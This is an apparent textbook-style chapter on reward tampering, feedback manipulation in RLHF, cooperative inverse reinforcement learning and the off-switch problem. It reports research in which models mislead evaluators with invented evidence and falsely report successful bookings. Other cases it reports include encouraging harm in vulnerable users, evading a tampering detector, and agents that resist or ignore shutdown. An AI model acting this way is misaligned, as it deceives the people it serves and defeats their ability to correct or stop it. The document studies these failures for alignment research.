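Goal preservation is also less reliable in agents that make mistakes. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider an agent that sometimes picks an action slightly worse than the best one, by at most ε. Discounting makes distant harm look small, so a self-modification that will do serious damage much later can pass as a tiny error now. In the worst case, the value lost after t steps is, up to a constant factor,

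$$\min\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this starts at 0.01 and by step 67 reaches 10, the most the agent could have earned. Agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong beliefs, goals or discount factors do not get worse over time in this way. The result assumes that the agent can modify itself in any way at any time and that no human corrects it. It therefore shows that the guarantee can fail, but not that a typical agent would get worse this fast.

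### Three missing arrows

The conclusions about both kinds of agent depend on certain arrows being absent from the diagrams. Everitt and colleagues state these absences as three assumptions and acknowledge that many real settings will not fully satisfy them.

**The reward function is private.** No arrow runs from any Θ to a later state, so the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. This assumption fails if others can inspect the reward function. For example, an agent negotiating with another might rewrite its reward function to prove that it will cooperate, and so get a better deal. The diagram then has the path A1 → Θ2 → S3 → R3, which gives even a TI-ignoring agent a possible reason to tamper.

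**The reward function is uninformative about the world.** No arrow runs from Θ*, the user's intended reward function, to the states. If one did, Θ* would affect both the user's corrections and later states, so the corrections would be informative about those states. A TI-considering agent might then tamper with its reward function just to see how the user reacts. This assumption seems hard to satisfy wherever the user also acts in the environment, since people's wishes affect what they do. TI-ignoring agents don't need it, because their simulated later actions don't depend on later reward functions.

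**The reward function is state-based.** The present reward function scores states of the world, not which reward function is in force later, so no arrow runs from Θ2 to the score that Θ1 gives at step 2. A designer could easily break this assumption by deducting points for every change to the reward function in order to prevent tampering, which would add this arrow. The user's corrections are changes too, so both kinds of agent would have a reason to avoid them. Everitt and colleagues (2016) raise another difficulty with punishing self-modification. Some changes are useful, such as ones that make the agent's code run faster, and it may be hard to write a rule that permits only those.

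### Influence as a side effect

Even when all three assumptions hold, an AI system can still change the reward function as a side effect. This matters most when the reward function represents a person's preferences. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compare ways of scoring an AI system that can alter a person's cognitive state. They use Θ for this state, which includes preferences, beliefs and moods.

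In one of the paper's examples, Bob has an AI system that can show him conspiracy theories. He hates them at first, so the first exposure scores −100 points. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and every later exposure scores 100. A system that scores each moment by Bob's preferences at that moment will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. This is the same tampering path as before, except that the system changes a person's preferences instead of a program.

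Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts out sceptical. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one, and will pull him back if he changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows the opposite effect. Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition will encourage him to become a poet, which will turn him into someone who wishes it hadn't encouraged him.

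Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the person's preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. This is broader than the instrumental control incentive. Derek's later dislike of poetry doesn't increase his assistant's reward, so no path to that reward needs to run through his changed preferences, but the assistant's best policy still changes them.

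Carroll and colleagues attribute scoring by initial preferences to the reward tampering paper, but the agents in that paper re-read their reward function at every step. A TI-ignoring agent would therefore follow Bob's new preferences once someone had updated its reward function. This helps only if the update reflects a free change of mind. Carroll and colleagues warn that someone who is already locked in may ask for more of the same.

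### Tampering with the inputs

An agent can also leave its reward function alone and feed it false information. One example from Everitt and colleagues is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination and stops driving. Current-reward-function optimisation doesn't prevent this, because it uses the current reward function for all scoring but still applies it to what the sensors report.

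To draw the problem, the diagram needs an observation O_t, which both the agent and the reward function receive, and a parameter that describes how observations relate to the world. Calling this parameter Θᴼ, the tampering path is

$$A_1 \to \Theta^{O}_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$$

Tampering means pushing Θᴼ outside its intended range. For example, taping a picture over a camera's lens is tampering, but turning the camera is normal use. An agent that navigates with the same camera the reward function uses has some reason to keep it working, because a blocked view makes its later actions worse. The agent loses that reason if the reward function uses a separate camera.

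In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models on a small game of this kind, in which an agent waters tomatoes but can also make them all look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 points when scored on how the tomatoes looked and 3.4 on the hidden measure of real performance. Çağatan and Zhao describe the gap as consistent with the model exploiting its observations. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.0 on both measures. The prompts did not state the goal or the scoring rules, so some of the gap may come from models misunderstanding the game.

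One possible defence is a history-based reward function, which depends on everything the agent has done and observed, not only its latest observation. If some fixed sequence of choices reliably completes the task, such a function could in principle give reward only for following that sequence. Everitt and colleagues concede that this is more an existence proof than a practical method, since anyone who knew the right policy in that much detail could program it directly.

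The paper's other suggestion comes from Hibbard, who proposed basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world. A robot that has taped a picture of a clean floor over its camera can still work out from its past actions and observations that the floor is dirty. If the reward depends on that belief instead of the camera image, the robot gains no reward from the picture.

A different form of time-inconsistency arises here because the beliefs come from a predictive model that may change. One model might represent 90% confidence that the floor is clean as (0.9, 0.1), while a retrained model might represent it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function designed for the old format would reward the robot for a dirty floor. A TI-considering agent may therefore have an incentive to preserve its predictive model, which could mean resisting further training. A TI-ignoring agent has no such incentive, provided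 the predictive model is private and the reward function stays fixed.

Belief-based rewards also work only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly and the agent's observations sometimes reveal whether it has done the task. When both conditions hold, designers can combine belief-based rewards with TI-ignoring current-reward-function optimisation. Everitt and colleagues conclude that, under their assumptions, the resulting agent gains nothing by tampering with its reward function or that function's inputs. Another option is direct learning, in which the agent treats what users tell it only as evidence about what they want.

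## Reward modelling from human feedback

For many tasks, nobody can write down a good reward function. A user may recognise a good summary or a clean room without being able to say exactly what makes it good. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) proposed learning the reward function from interaction with the user, then training an agent to maximise it with reinforcement learning. For language models, the standard version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

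In reward modelling, the reward function comes entirely from feedback, whereas in the previous section's examples an owner occasionally corrected an existing one. Anything that changes the feedback can therefore change the reward.

### The path through feedback

Everitt and colleagues built their 2019 diagram of reward modelling by adding two kinds of node to an ordinary Markov decision process. Θᴴ is a latent node that represents the human's preferences. D_i is the feedback at step i, which could be a comparison, a demonstration or a numerical score. Two formulas describe how they fit in:

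$$D_i = G(S_1, A_1, \dots, S_i, A_i;\,\Theta^H) \qquad\qquad R_i = M(S_i \mid D_1, \dots, D_{i-1})$$

G is the process that produces feedback, in which a person looks at what the agent has done so far and reacts according to their preferences, Θᴴ. M is the reward model, trained on all the earlier feedback. Everitt and colleagues left M out of the graph to keep it simple, so arrows run directly from feedback to later rewards. They had to keep Θᴴ because a person's preferences make their separate pieces of feedback resemble one another even when none of them causes another.

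Three kinds of path lead from the first action to reward:

- A1 → S2 → R2, where the action changes the world and the reward model scores the result.
- A1 → D1 → R2, where a person reacts to the action, and their reaction changes how the reward model scores the next state.
- A1 → S2 → D2 → R3, where the action changes the situation in which the person gives later feedback.

Under the path criterion, the last two allow an instrumental control incentive on the feedback, which the 2019 paper does not discuss. In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues call the resulting problem feedback tampering and treat it as a way of tampering with the reward function. In one of their hypothetical examples, an agent receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to send itself an update that always gives maximum reward.

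Feedback is not itself a reward in this diagram. Praise benefits the agent only if it raises the reward model's scores for later states.

The graph has no path from the agent's actions to Θᴴ, so it rules out any incentive to change what the person wants. This assumes that the agent can't influence people's preferences, which may be wrong. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) describes a personal assistant that makes its user easier to satisfy by getting them addicted to games. Showing this in the graph would require a separate preference node for each time step, as with the changeable reward parameter in the previous section.

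### Doing the job or misleading the rater

Suppose a cleaning robot has one shift in a flat with five rooms. It can vacuum, which leaves three rooms clean and two dusty, or it can sweep the dust under the rugs in all five. The owner then rates each room and approves it if it looks clean. The owner also lifts one rug in ten, and rejects the room if there is dust underneath.

The reward model has the robot's full work record, so it can distinguish vacuumed, swept and dusty rooms. It gives each kind of room a score equal to the fraction that the owner approved, or 0 if the owner has not rated any. The robot's reward is the sum of the five rooms' scores.

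| | Vacuum | Sweep under rugs |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms that look clean | 3 | 5 |
| Rooms that are clean | 3 | 0 |
| Expected reward if the owner lifts one rug in ten | 3 | **4.5** |
| Expected reward if the owner lifts every rug | **3** | 0 |

Misleading the owner yields more reward than doing the job. If the owner lifts each rug with probability p, sweeping dirt under the rugs yields an expected reward of 5(1 − p), so vacuuming yields more only if p is above 0.4.

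The test for an instrumental control incentive on the feedback keeps the rooms as they are but uses the feedback that the other method would have produced. When the owner lifts one rug in ten, the optimal robot sweeps. If it had vacuumed, the owner would never have rated a swept room. With that feedback, the five swept rooms would earn 0 instead of 4.5, so the incentive is present.

The incentive to influence the feedback is also present when the owner lifts every rug. The optimal robot then vacuums and earns 3. If it vacuumed but received the feedback from a shift of sweeping, the vacuumed rooms would be unrated and it would earn 0. An honest robot also needs good feedback, and neither the graph nor the formula distinguishes earning it from getting it by deception.

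Adding nodes to the diagram would help only a little in identifying tampering. A more detailed diagram could have separate nodes for how clean the rooms are and how clean they look, with arrows from both to the feedback. But a robot that hides dust and one that turns on the lights so its owner can inspect the floor both affect the feedback through how the rooms look. As with reward functions, classifying an action as tampering requires conditions from outside the graph, such as whether the owner knows where the dust went.

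### Training the reward model first

The simplest way to remove the path is to collect all the feedback before the agent acts, then freeze the reward model. No arrow then runs from the agent's actions to the feedback, so the agent has no incentive to influence it.

But the path A1 → S2 → R2 and the reward model's mistakes remain. Suppose the owner again lifted one rug in ten, and trained the model on rooms that a different robot had swept or vacuumed. Swept rooms would score about 0.9, so the new robot would sweep. It would mislead its owner without gaining anything from the owner's reaction.

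In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found this pattern with real people. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For the questions, they used reward models trained on two sets of human judgements collected by other researchers, one about answers to this kind of question and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they imitated a hurried evaluator by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests.

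Thirty-five paid evaluators then judged answers, spending up to three minutes on each, and 10 paid students judged programs, spending up to ten minutes on each. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
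| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely improved. The question-answering model learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and the programming model wrote less readable code that passed the tests evaluators tended to try. These evaluators' judgements played no part in training, so the models had no incentive to influence them. The models still misled the evaluators because the training rewards had weaknesses similar to the evaluators' own.

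A frozen reward model can also encourage behaviour that neither deceives nor helps anyone. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked with Meta's chatbot, whose users can react to a message with a heart. They trained a reward model to predict hearts from a million past messages, then trained versions of a Llama 3 model on a mixture of rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

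| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart rate | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

About one message in a thousand received a heart, so even the 28% rise meant roughly three more hearts per 10,000 messages. Users often gave hearts at the end of a conversation, and messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one in the training data. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who were still writing. Its helpfulness score also fell by 16%, compared with 4% for the middle version.

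### Continuing to collect feedback

A reward model becomes less reliable as the agent starts producing outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. Developers therefore often collect feedback on the new outputs and retrain the reward model, which restores the arrow from the agent's actions to the feedback.

The incentive to shape the feedback can return, depending on which reward model scores later states. If an action gets credit for scores from later reward models, the path A1 → D1 → R2 counts, and the agent can increase its reward by shaping the feedback. TI-ignoring current-reward-function optimisation can remove this incentive here too.

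Some methods skip the reward model and train directly on feedback. The feedback is then the utility node, so misleading a user into giving better feedback immediately increases utility. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In each round, their language model held conversations, received the equivalent of a thumbs up or down, and was trained on the results.

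In one setting, the model was a booking assistant whose booking tool always failed. Users could not see the tool and tended to give bad ratings when the assistant reported an error. The model learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the user should travel.

In another setting, users asked for support with a personal problem, and the model could read a short description of each user. Only 2% of users would reward it for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to identify those users and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In a diagram, an information link would run from the description to the model's decision. Since the best reply depends on the description, the graph allows a response incentive on the user's vulnerability. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotators who rate it. Without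 that link, the model cannot tailor its behaviour to individual raters, but it can still exploit weaknesses they share.

The researchers also tried to prevent the behaviour by having a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the booking assistant from falsely reporting success, but it learned to steer users away from booking. In the support setting, adding ordinary safety data had little effect even when it made up 75% of the training data. The users were simulated, so the study shows that training can produce these strategies when they are rewarded, but not how often real users would reward them.

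The path through feedback can also matter when the model is not seeking reward. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a model to give two kinds of answer to prompts containing the words "can you". About half were good answers that mentioned "AI", and the rest were poor answers that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the model's answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79% of the time, so it was not favouring the word itself.

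The resulting comparisons still favoured answers that mentioned "AI". In 41% of pairs only the preferred answer mentioned it, and in 0.1% only the rejected answer did. For human raters, the figures were 36% and 1.3%. A comparison records which answer is better but not why, so the reward model learned to reward both quality and the word "AI". The share of answers mentioning "AI" rose from 19% before reinforcement learning to 100% afterwards.

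Two further experiments help to separate the paths:

- **Through feedback:** Hahm and colleagues used comparisons of the first model's answers to train reward models for two models that had not learned to link the word with quality. The share of answers mentioning "AI" rose from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other.
- **Through the answers themselves:** They returned to the first model and scored its answers with independent reward models that slightly disliked the word. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers still made "AI" more common, because the answers that mentioned it were better.

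By the fifth round, repeated retraining had made the word "AI" spread much more slowly, but it had also slowed the improvement in answer quality. Almost all the new answers mentioned "AI" by then, so comparing them gave the reward model little information about the word.

The experiment shows that a model's outputs can shape its own reward model through ordinary RLHF. It does not show that a model would learn to exploit this influence for reward, because the researchers built in the behaviour. They do not settle whether the same pattern arises in normal training.

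### Asking about actions the agent did not take

Another remedy changes what the feedback is about. Normally an agent acts and a person rates that action, so an action that corrupts the rating can benefit from its own effect. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, break this connection. At each step the agent does the following:

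1. It draws an action a from its policy and carries it out.
2. It separately draws a query k from the same policy, and asks how much the person would approve of k in the current situation.
3. It makes k more or less likely in future according to the answer. The answer has no direct effect on the probability of a.

The person's approval should already take long-term consequences into account, so the agent does not add up future scores. The method also needs an assumption about tampering: it may raise or lower the recorded score, but by the same amount whichever query the agent asks about. If δ(s, k) is the person's true approval of k in state s, the recorded score is δ(s, k) + c(s′), where s′ is the state that results from a. The average change to the policy's parameters θ is then proportional to

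$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c(s'))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c(s')]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]$$

The gradient ∇ gives the direction that makes k more likely. The last term splits into a product because a and k are independent, and the product's second factor is zero because probabilities add up to 1. The corruption therefore cancels on average. If k were the same as a, the term would not split this way, and actions that raise the score by tampering would become more likely.

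In a diagram of a single step, the action affects the recorded score through s′, while the query has no path to s′. An agent that chose only the query would therefore have no incentive to corrupt the score. But the same policy chooses both the action and the query. If a single policy node Π represents it, the diagram again contains the path Π → A → S′ → score, and a policy that tampers would still get higher recorded scores. The protection comes from the learning rule, which never credits an action for its effect on the score. Uesato and colleagues similarly note that a version of their algorithm based on Q-learning can converge on tampering if it omits one correction to the learning rule, even though the feedback is the same.

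They tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world that Kumar and colleagues designed for studying tampering. REALab stores feedback in physical objects. For example, the distance between two blocks can represent a number, which the agent can change by pushing them. Most simulators instead send reward through a channel the agent cannot alter. In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 point each, then unlocks a door to reach a large one worth 10.

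| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with feedback the agent cannot touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row suggests that an agent disturbs the blocks by accident about 6% of the time. Most of the improvement came from using approval without adding up future scores, which cut tampering from 78% to 18%. Decoupling accounted for the rest. The agent trained with a detector learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and often avoided setting off the detector.

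In this experiment, approval came from a neural network already trained on the true reward, so the simulated rater knew the task well. The assumption about tampering may also fail with people. For example, a robot that convinced its owner that dust belongs under rugs would raise the score for sweeping but not for vacuuming. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption excludes many realistic kinds of corruption.

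*MONA* also relies on approval, and its analysis finds that the agent still has an incentive to make a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. The approval must also come from a prediction rather than from what actually happens next. When the researchers instead based approval on the results of letting a frozen model finish the task, the agent learned to exploit that model, and multi-step reward hacking returned.

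### Recursive reward modelling

All these schemes need someone who can judge the agent's work, and judging becomes harder as the work gets more complex. Leike and colleagues' proposal includes recursive reward modelling, in which agents trained earlier help people evaluate later ones. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes a sequence in which the first agent, A₀, learns from human feedback alone. A₀ then helps provide the feedback that trains A₁, which helps train A₂, and so on. For example, one agent might check the sources in a report so that a person can judge the next agent's writing.

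In the 2019 diagram, Everitt and colleagues treat these helpers as part of G, the process that produces feedback. They considered giving each helper its own decision and utility nodes, but found that this complicated the diagram without adding much insight.

If the helpers are frozen, leaving them out of the diagram does not change the conclusion about feedback. A frozen helper responds to its inputs in a fixed way, so it can be part of G, and the path from the new agent's action through feedback to reward remains. But the diagram no longer shows whether the agent influences the person or the helper. For example, a report could fool a source-checking program with a fake citation that the person never sees.

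The diagram also omits the helper's own incentives. If people rewarded a source-checking helper for reports that satisfied them, its own diagram would have a path from its report, through their reaction, to its reward. The helper may have learned to reassure people instead of finding errors, and the next agent's reward model would then learn from those reassurances. Drawing the helper separately would at least show this possibility.

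The simplification is least reliable when the helpers keep learning. G then changes in response to the new agent's behaviour, and a helper that receives more reward when the new agent does well may learn to approve its mistakes. A multi-agent influence diagram could represent the decisions and rewards of both the helpers and the new agent, but the single-decision criterion would miss this adaptation, as it does with an actor and its critic.

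## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

In reward modelling, the agent maximises an estimate of what a human wants, and it can influence the feedback behind that estimate. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning instead makes the human's actual reward the objective. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. Only the human knows the reward function, so the robot has to learn about it from what the human does.

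Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning also infers a reward function from behaviour, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two problems with giving a robot the inferred function as its own. First, a robot that watches its owner in the morning may learn that she wants coffee, but it shouldn't try to get coffee for itself. Second, a person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher. She would teach the robot more by explaining the steps and showing it where she keeps the spare coffee. In the cooperative game, the robot always pursues the human's reward, and the human has a reason to teach because both receive more reward when the robot understands what she wants.

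"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives an example in which a human and a robot make office supplies. The human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose θ is 0.52, so the human slightly prefers paperclips. If she worked alone, she would make two paperclips. A robot that expects people to act as if they were alone would conclude that θ is above 0.5 and make 90 more, for a total reward of about 92 × 0.52 = 47.8. If she makes one of each, and the robot takes this to mean that she hardly cares which she gets, it makes 50 of each and the total is 51. Her own items are worth 0.04 less, but the robot's are worth 3.2 more.

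This works only if the robot interprets the human's signal correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the optimal pair of policies as the best pair the human and robot could choose if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned θ, but real people and robots don't have that chance to coordinate.

### The arrows compared with reward modelling

Everitt and colleagues drew the game as a multi-agent influence diagram in their 2019 comparison of schemes. They started from a Markov decision process with the AI's actions A1, A2 and so on. To this they added the human's actions, written here as H1, H2 and so on, and a preference parameter, Θᴴ, which only the human observes. Both players choose their actions to maximize the same reward nodes.

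The human's actions play the role that feedback D plays in reward modelling, but they connect to the rest of the diagram differently.

| Connection | Reward modelling | Cooperative game |
|---|---|---|
| From preferences to what the human provides | Θᴴ → D1 | Θᴴ → H1 |
| From preferences to reward | only through feedback | Θᴴ → R2 |
| From what the human provides to reward | D1 → R2 | only through the state |
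| From what the human provides to the next state | none | H1 → S2 |
| From what the human provides to the AI's next action | none | H1 → A2 |

The second row shows what Everitt and colleagues call a key difference between the schemes. In reward modelling, an agent that obtains misleading feedback changes its own reward. In the cooperative game, misleading behaviour by the human misinforms the AI but does not change the reward function. For example, a cleaning robot in this game that hides dust under the rugs gains no reward from its owner's approval if she wants a clean floor.

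The disadvantage is that nobody can show this reward to the AI, so it may finish the task still unsure how well it did. It has to maximise *expected* reward, given its beliefs about Θᴴ, and those beliefs depend on how it interprets the human.

### What direct learning rules out

In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues treat the cooperative game as an example of direct learning. A direct learner tries to maximise the user's true reward function, Θ*, and uses the data D that the user provides only as evidence about it. At least in theory, there is no implemented reward function left to tamper with. The agent could still tamper with the evidence, so they ask when it would have a reason to. They adapt their three assumptions about changeable reward functions to the user's data, and each again removes some arrows from the diagram:

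- The user's data are private to the agent, so no arrow runs from D to a later state.
- The data reveal nothing about how the world will develop, so no arrow runs from Θ* to the states.
- Rewards do not depend on the data, so no arrow runs from D to a reward.

Under the first and third assumptions, every directed path from the data to a reward passes through one of the agent's own later actions:

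$$A_1 \to D_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$$

If D2 matters only because the agent will act on it, the agent can benefit from changing D2 only by making it more informative. Under the second assumption, D2 can be informative only about Θ*. Everitt and colleagues conclude that a direct learner's only possible reason to influence the user's data is to learn more about what the user wants.

Reward modelling does not guarantee this. But Everitt and colleagues consider the result somewhat weaker than the one for TI-ignoring agents, because the agent still has a reason to seek more information.

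### The price of a better answer

Suppose a robot is clearing a hallway and finds a stack of boxes. Its owner wants it either to keep them or to throw them out, and the robot considers both equally likely. The right choice is worth +1 and the wrong one −1. If the robot acts immediately, its expected reward is 0. If it waits, the owner will give an answer that is right 90% of the time. Acting on that answer has an expected reward of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which is 0.8 more than acting immediately.

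The robot might find it easier to throw the boxes out and pressure the owner into saying she wanted that. If her answer determined the reward, as it does in reward modelling, this would earn the full +1. A direct learner's expected reward would fall back to 0, because an owner who gives the same answer whatever she wants gives the robot no information about her preferences.

Making the owner's answer more accurate does raise the expected reward. Suppose the robot can stand in the doorway and question her about every box until her answer is 99% accurate. The expected reward then rises by 0.18 to 0.98. If the delay is a loss of 0.3 to the owner, she ends up worse off overall.

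| | Expected reward for the boxes | Owner's total benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Act immediately | 0 | 0 |
| Take the one-word answer | 0.8 | **0.8** |
| Block the doorway | **0.98** | 0.68 |

A robot whose reward function covers only the boxes would block the doorway. A robot that also counted the owner's time would let her leave, but only because so little is at stake. If the boxes were worth ±100, the extra accuracy would be worth 18, and this robot would detain her too. Everitt and colleagues similarly warn about an agent that forcefully interrogates its user.

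### When the human's actions also change the world

The cooperative diagram does not satisfy the first assumption, because the human acts in the same world as the AI. Her action affects the next state (H1 → S2) as well as providing evidence. Everitt and colleagues do not test their assumptions on this diagram. The analysis below applies the path criterion to the AI's decisions while holding the human's policy fixed.

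One path now reaches reward without passing through any later action by the AI:

$$A_1 \to S_2 \to H_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$$

The graph therefore allows the robot an incentive to influence what the human does, whether or not her actions reveal her preferences. The robot could leave the boxes where the owner will trip over them, so that she throws them out herself. If she does want them gone, this may be no worse than a clumsy reminder. But a robot that is wrongly confident about her wishes would steer her towards the wrong outcome because it expects a reward for doing so.

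The second assumption is also doubtful, because preferences still affect the state through the human's actions, even though no arrow runs directly from Θᴴ to the state. The AI may have an incentive to learn what she will do next, as well as what she wants, and may influence her in order to find out.

The third assumption holds in the 2019 diagram, where reward depends on the state and Θᴴ, but not in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' original definition of the game, where reward also depends on the human's action. This dependence is realistic, since people care how much work they have to do, but it gives the AI another reason to influence their actions.

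### When the model of the human is wrong

To learn from the owner's answer, the robot needs to know how likely she is to give each answer under each possible preference. It can't learn this by comparing her answers with the true reward, because it never observes the true reward. Everitt and colleagues point out that the designer has to specify how her answers depend on her preferences. A common choice is to assume that people are noisily rational, meaning they usually choose the best option and make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. But someone the AI has pressured or deceived may not behave that way.

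In the hallway example, the robot expected an owner trapped in her doorway to be right 99% of the time. Suppose she would actually say anything to get away, and is right only half the time. The robot still blocks the doorway because it expects a reward of 0.98, and it never learns that the true expected reward is 0.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes a case in which an AI misjudges the effect of its own manipulation. A human has one of three preferences and reports it to the AI. The AI can manipulate the human first, which distorts the report, and then correct for the distortion it expects. If its model of the human is right, manipulation gives an expected utility above 2/3. If the model is wrong, the correction produces the wrong answer and the expected utility is −2/3, which is worse than shutting down. An AI that leaves the human alone and follows the report gets 2/3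 in either case.

A robot's list of things a person might care about can also be wrong. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies robots that receive orders, infer the preferences behind them and then decide whether to obey. A robot will not follow an order if no preferences in its model would make that order the best choice. For example, a robot whose model leaves out sentimental value would treat an order to keep a broken lamp as a mistake. The paper shows that leaving out features that matter to the human makes a robot less obedient than it should be, while adding irrelevant ones makes it more obedient, so it recommends the more complex model when in doubt.

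As another safeguard, Everitt and colleagues suggest making a direct learner TI-ignoring about changes to its own learning process. The learner would then have no reason to stop the user from replacing that process with a simpler one that just adopts the current reward function.

### The off-switch game

If the AI doesn't know what the human wants, it may have a reason to let her switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) consider a robot with three options. It can bypass human oversight and immediately take an action worth U to the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or press the off switch.

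A rational human who knows U allows the action only when U is positive. Waiting is therefore at least as good as the better of the other two options:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \;\geq\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0)$$

Waiting for the human's decision is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The decision has value of information because the robot can learn something about U from it. The robot also gets a response incentive on its off switch, without anyone writing code for that purpose.

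The result changes if the human makes mistakes. Suppose the action is worth +1 or −1, the robot thinks it is good with probability p, and the human judges it correctly with probability q. Acting immediately is worth 2p − 1 and waiting is worth p + q − 1, so the robot prefers waiting to acting only when q is greater than p. For a human who is right 90% of the time:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act immediately | Wait for the human |
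|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | **0.4** |
| 80% | 0.6 | **0.7** |
| 95% | **0.9** | 0.85 |

In general, the more the robot learns about what the human wants, the less reason it has to listen to her. Sometimes that is desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. Milli and colleagues prove that if a human sometimes gives bad orders, a robot that models her correctly serves her better than one that always obeys.

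Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more options to choose from. Designers therefore can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. But the robot does need some uncertainty, because *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is boundedly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

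The game also assumes that the human is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know from those sources, and then decide for itself.

### Carey's objection

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) argues that an AI can lose its incentive to obey shutdown commands when something has gone wrong with it, which is when people most need an off switch. In the paper's example, an AI can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error that makes the AI value the risky action at 2 + 52θ.

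The faulty AI is uncertain about θ, but it believes the risky action is worth at least 2 whatever the human wants. No value of θ would change its decision, so it ignores her orders. In 5% of cases the AI is faulty and θ is 1, and she loses 50. These cases contribute −2.5 to the expected reward, while the rest can contribute at most 1.9. Letting her order a shutdown after the risky action begins does not help, since the faulty AI expects to gain by continuing.

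Carey then makes the AI shut down automatically when told to. The human can now order the safe action and shut the AI down if it disobeys, which gives an expected reward of 0.9. But the faulty version of the AI avoids the situation in which the switch works if it can. Rewarding the AI for accepting shutdown doesn't reliably help. A large reward makes even a working AI shut down unnecessarily, while one that exactly compensates for the reward lost by shutting down fails if avoiding the switch brings even a tiny benefit.

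A causal influence diagram would not reveal this fault, because a wrong sign changes the function that relates Θᴴ to reward but leaves the arrow between them in place.

Milli and colleagues had already proposed a way to detect a bad model. The robot obeys for a trial period while it checks how well its model predicts the human's orders, and it keeps obeying if the predictions are poor. Carey replies that this check can fail along with the rest of the system. Suppose a robot mistakes two different actions for the same one and always performs the worse of the two. The human keeps ordering the better action and the robot predicts this perfectly, so it passes the test and then stops obeying. If the better action was shutting down, the human has lost control of the robot.

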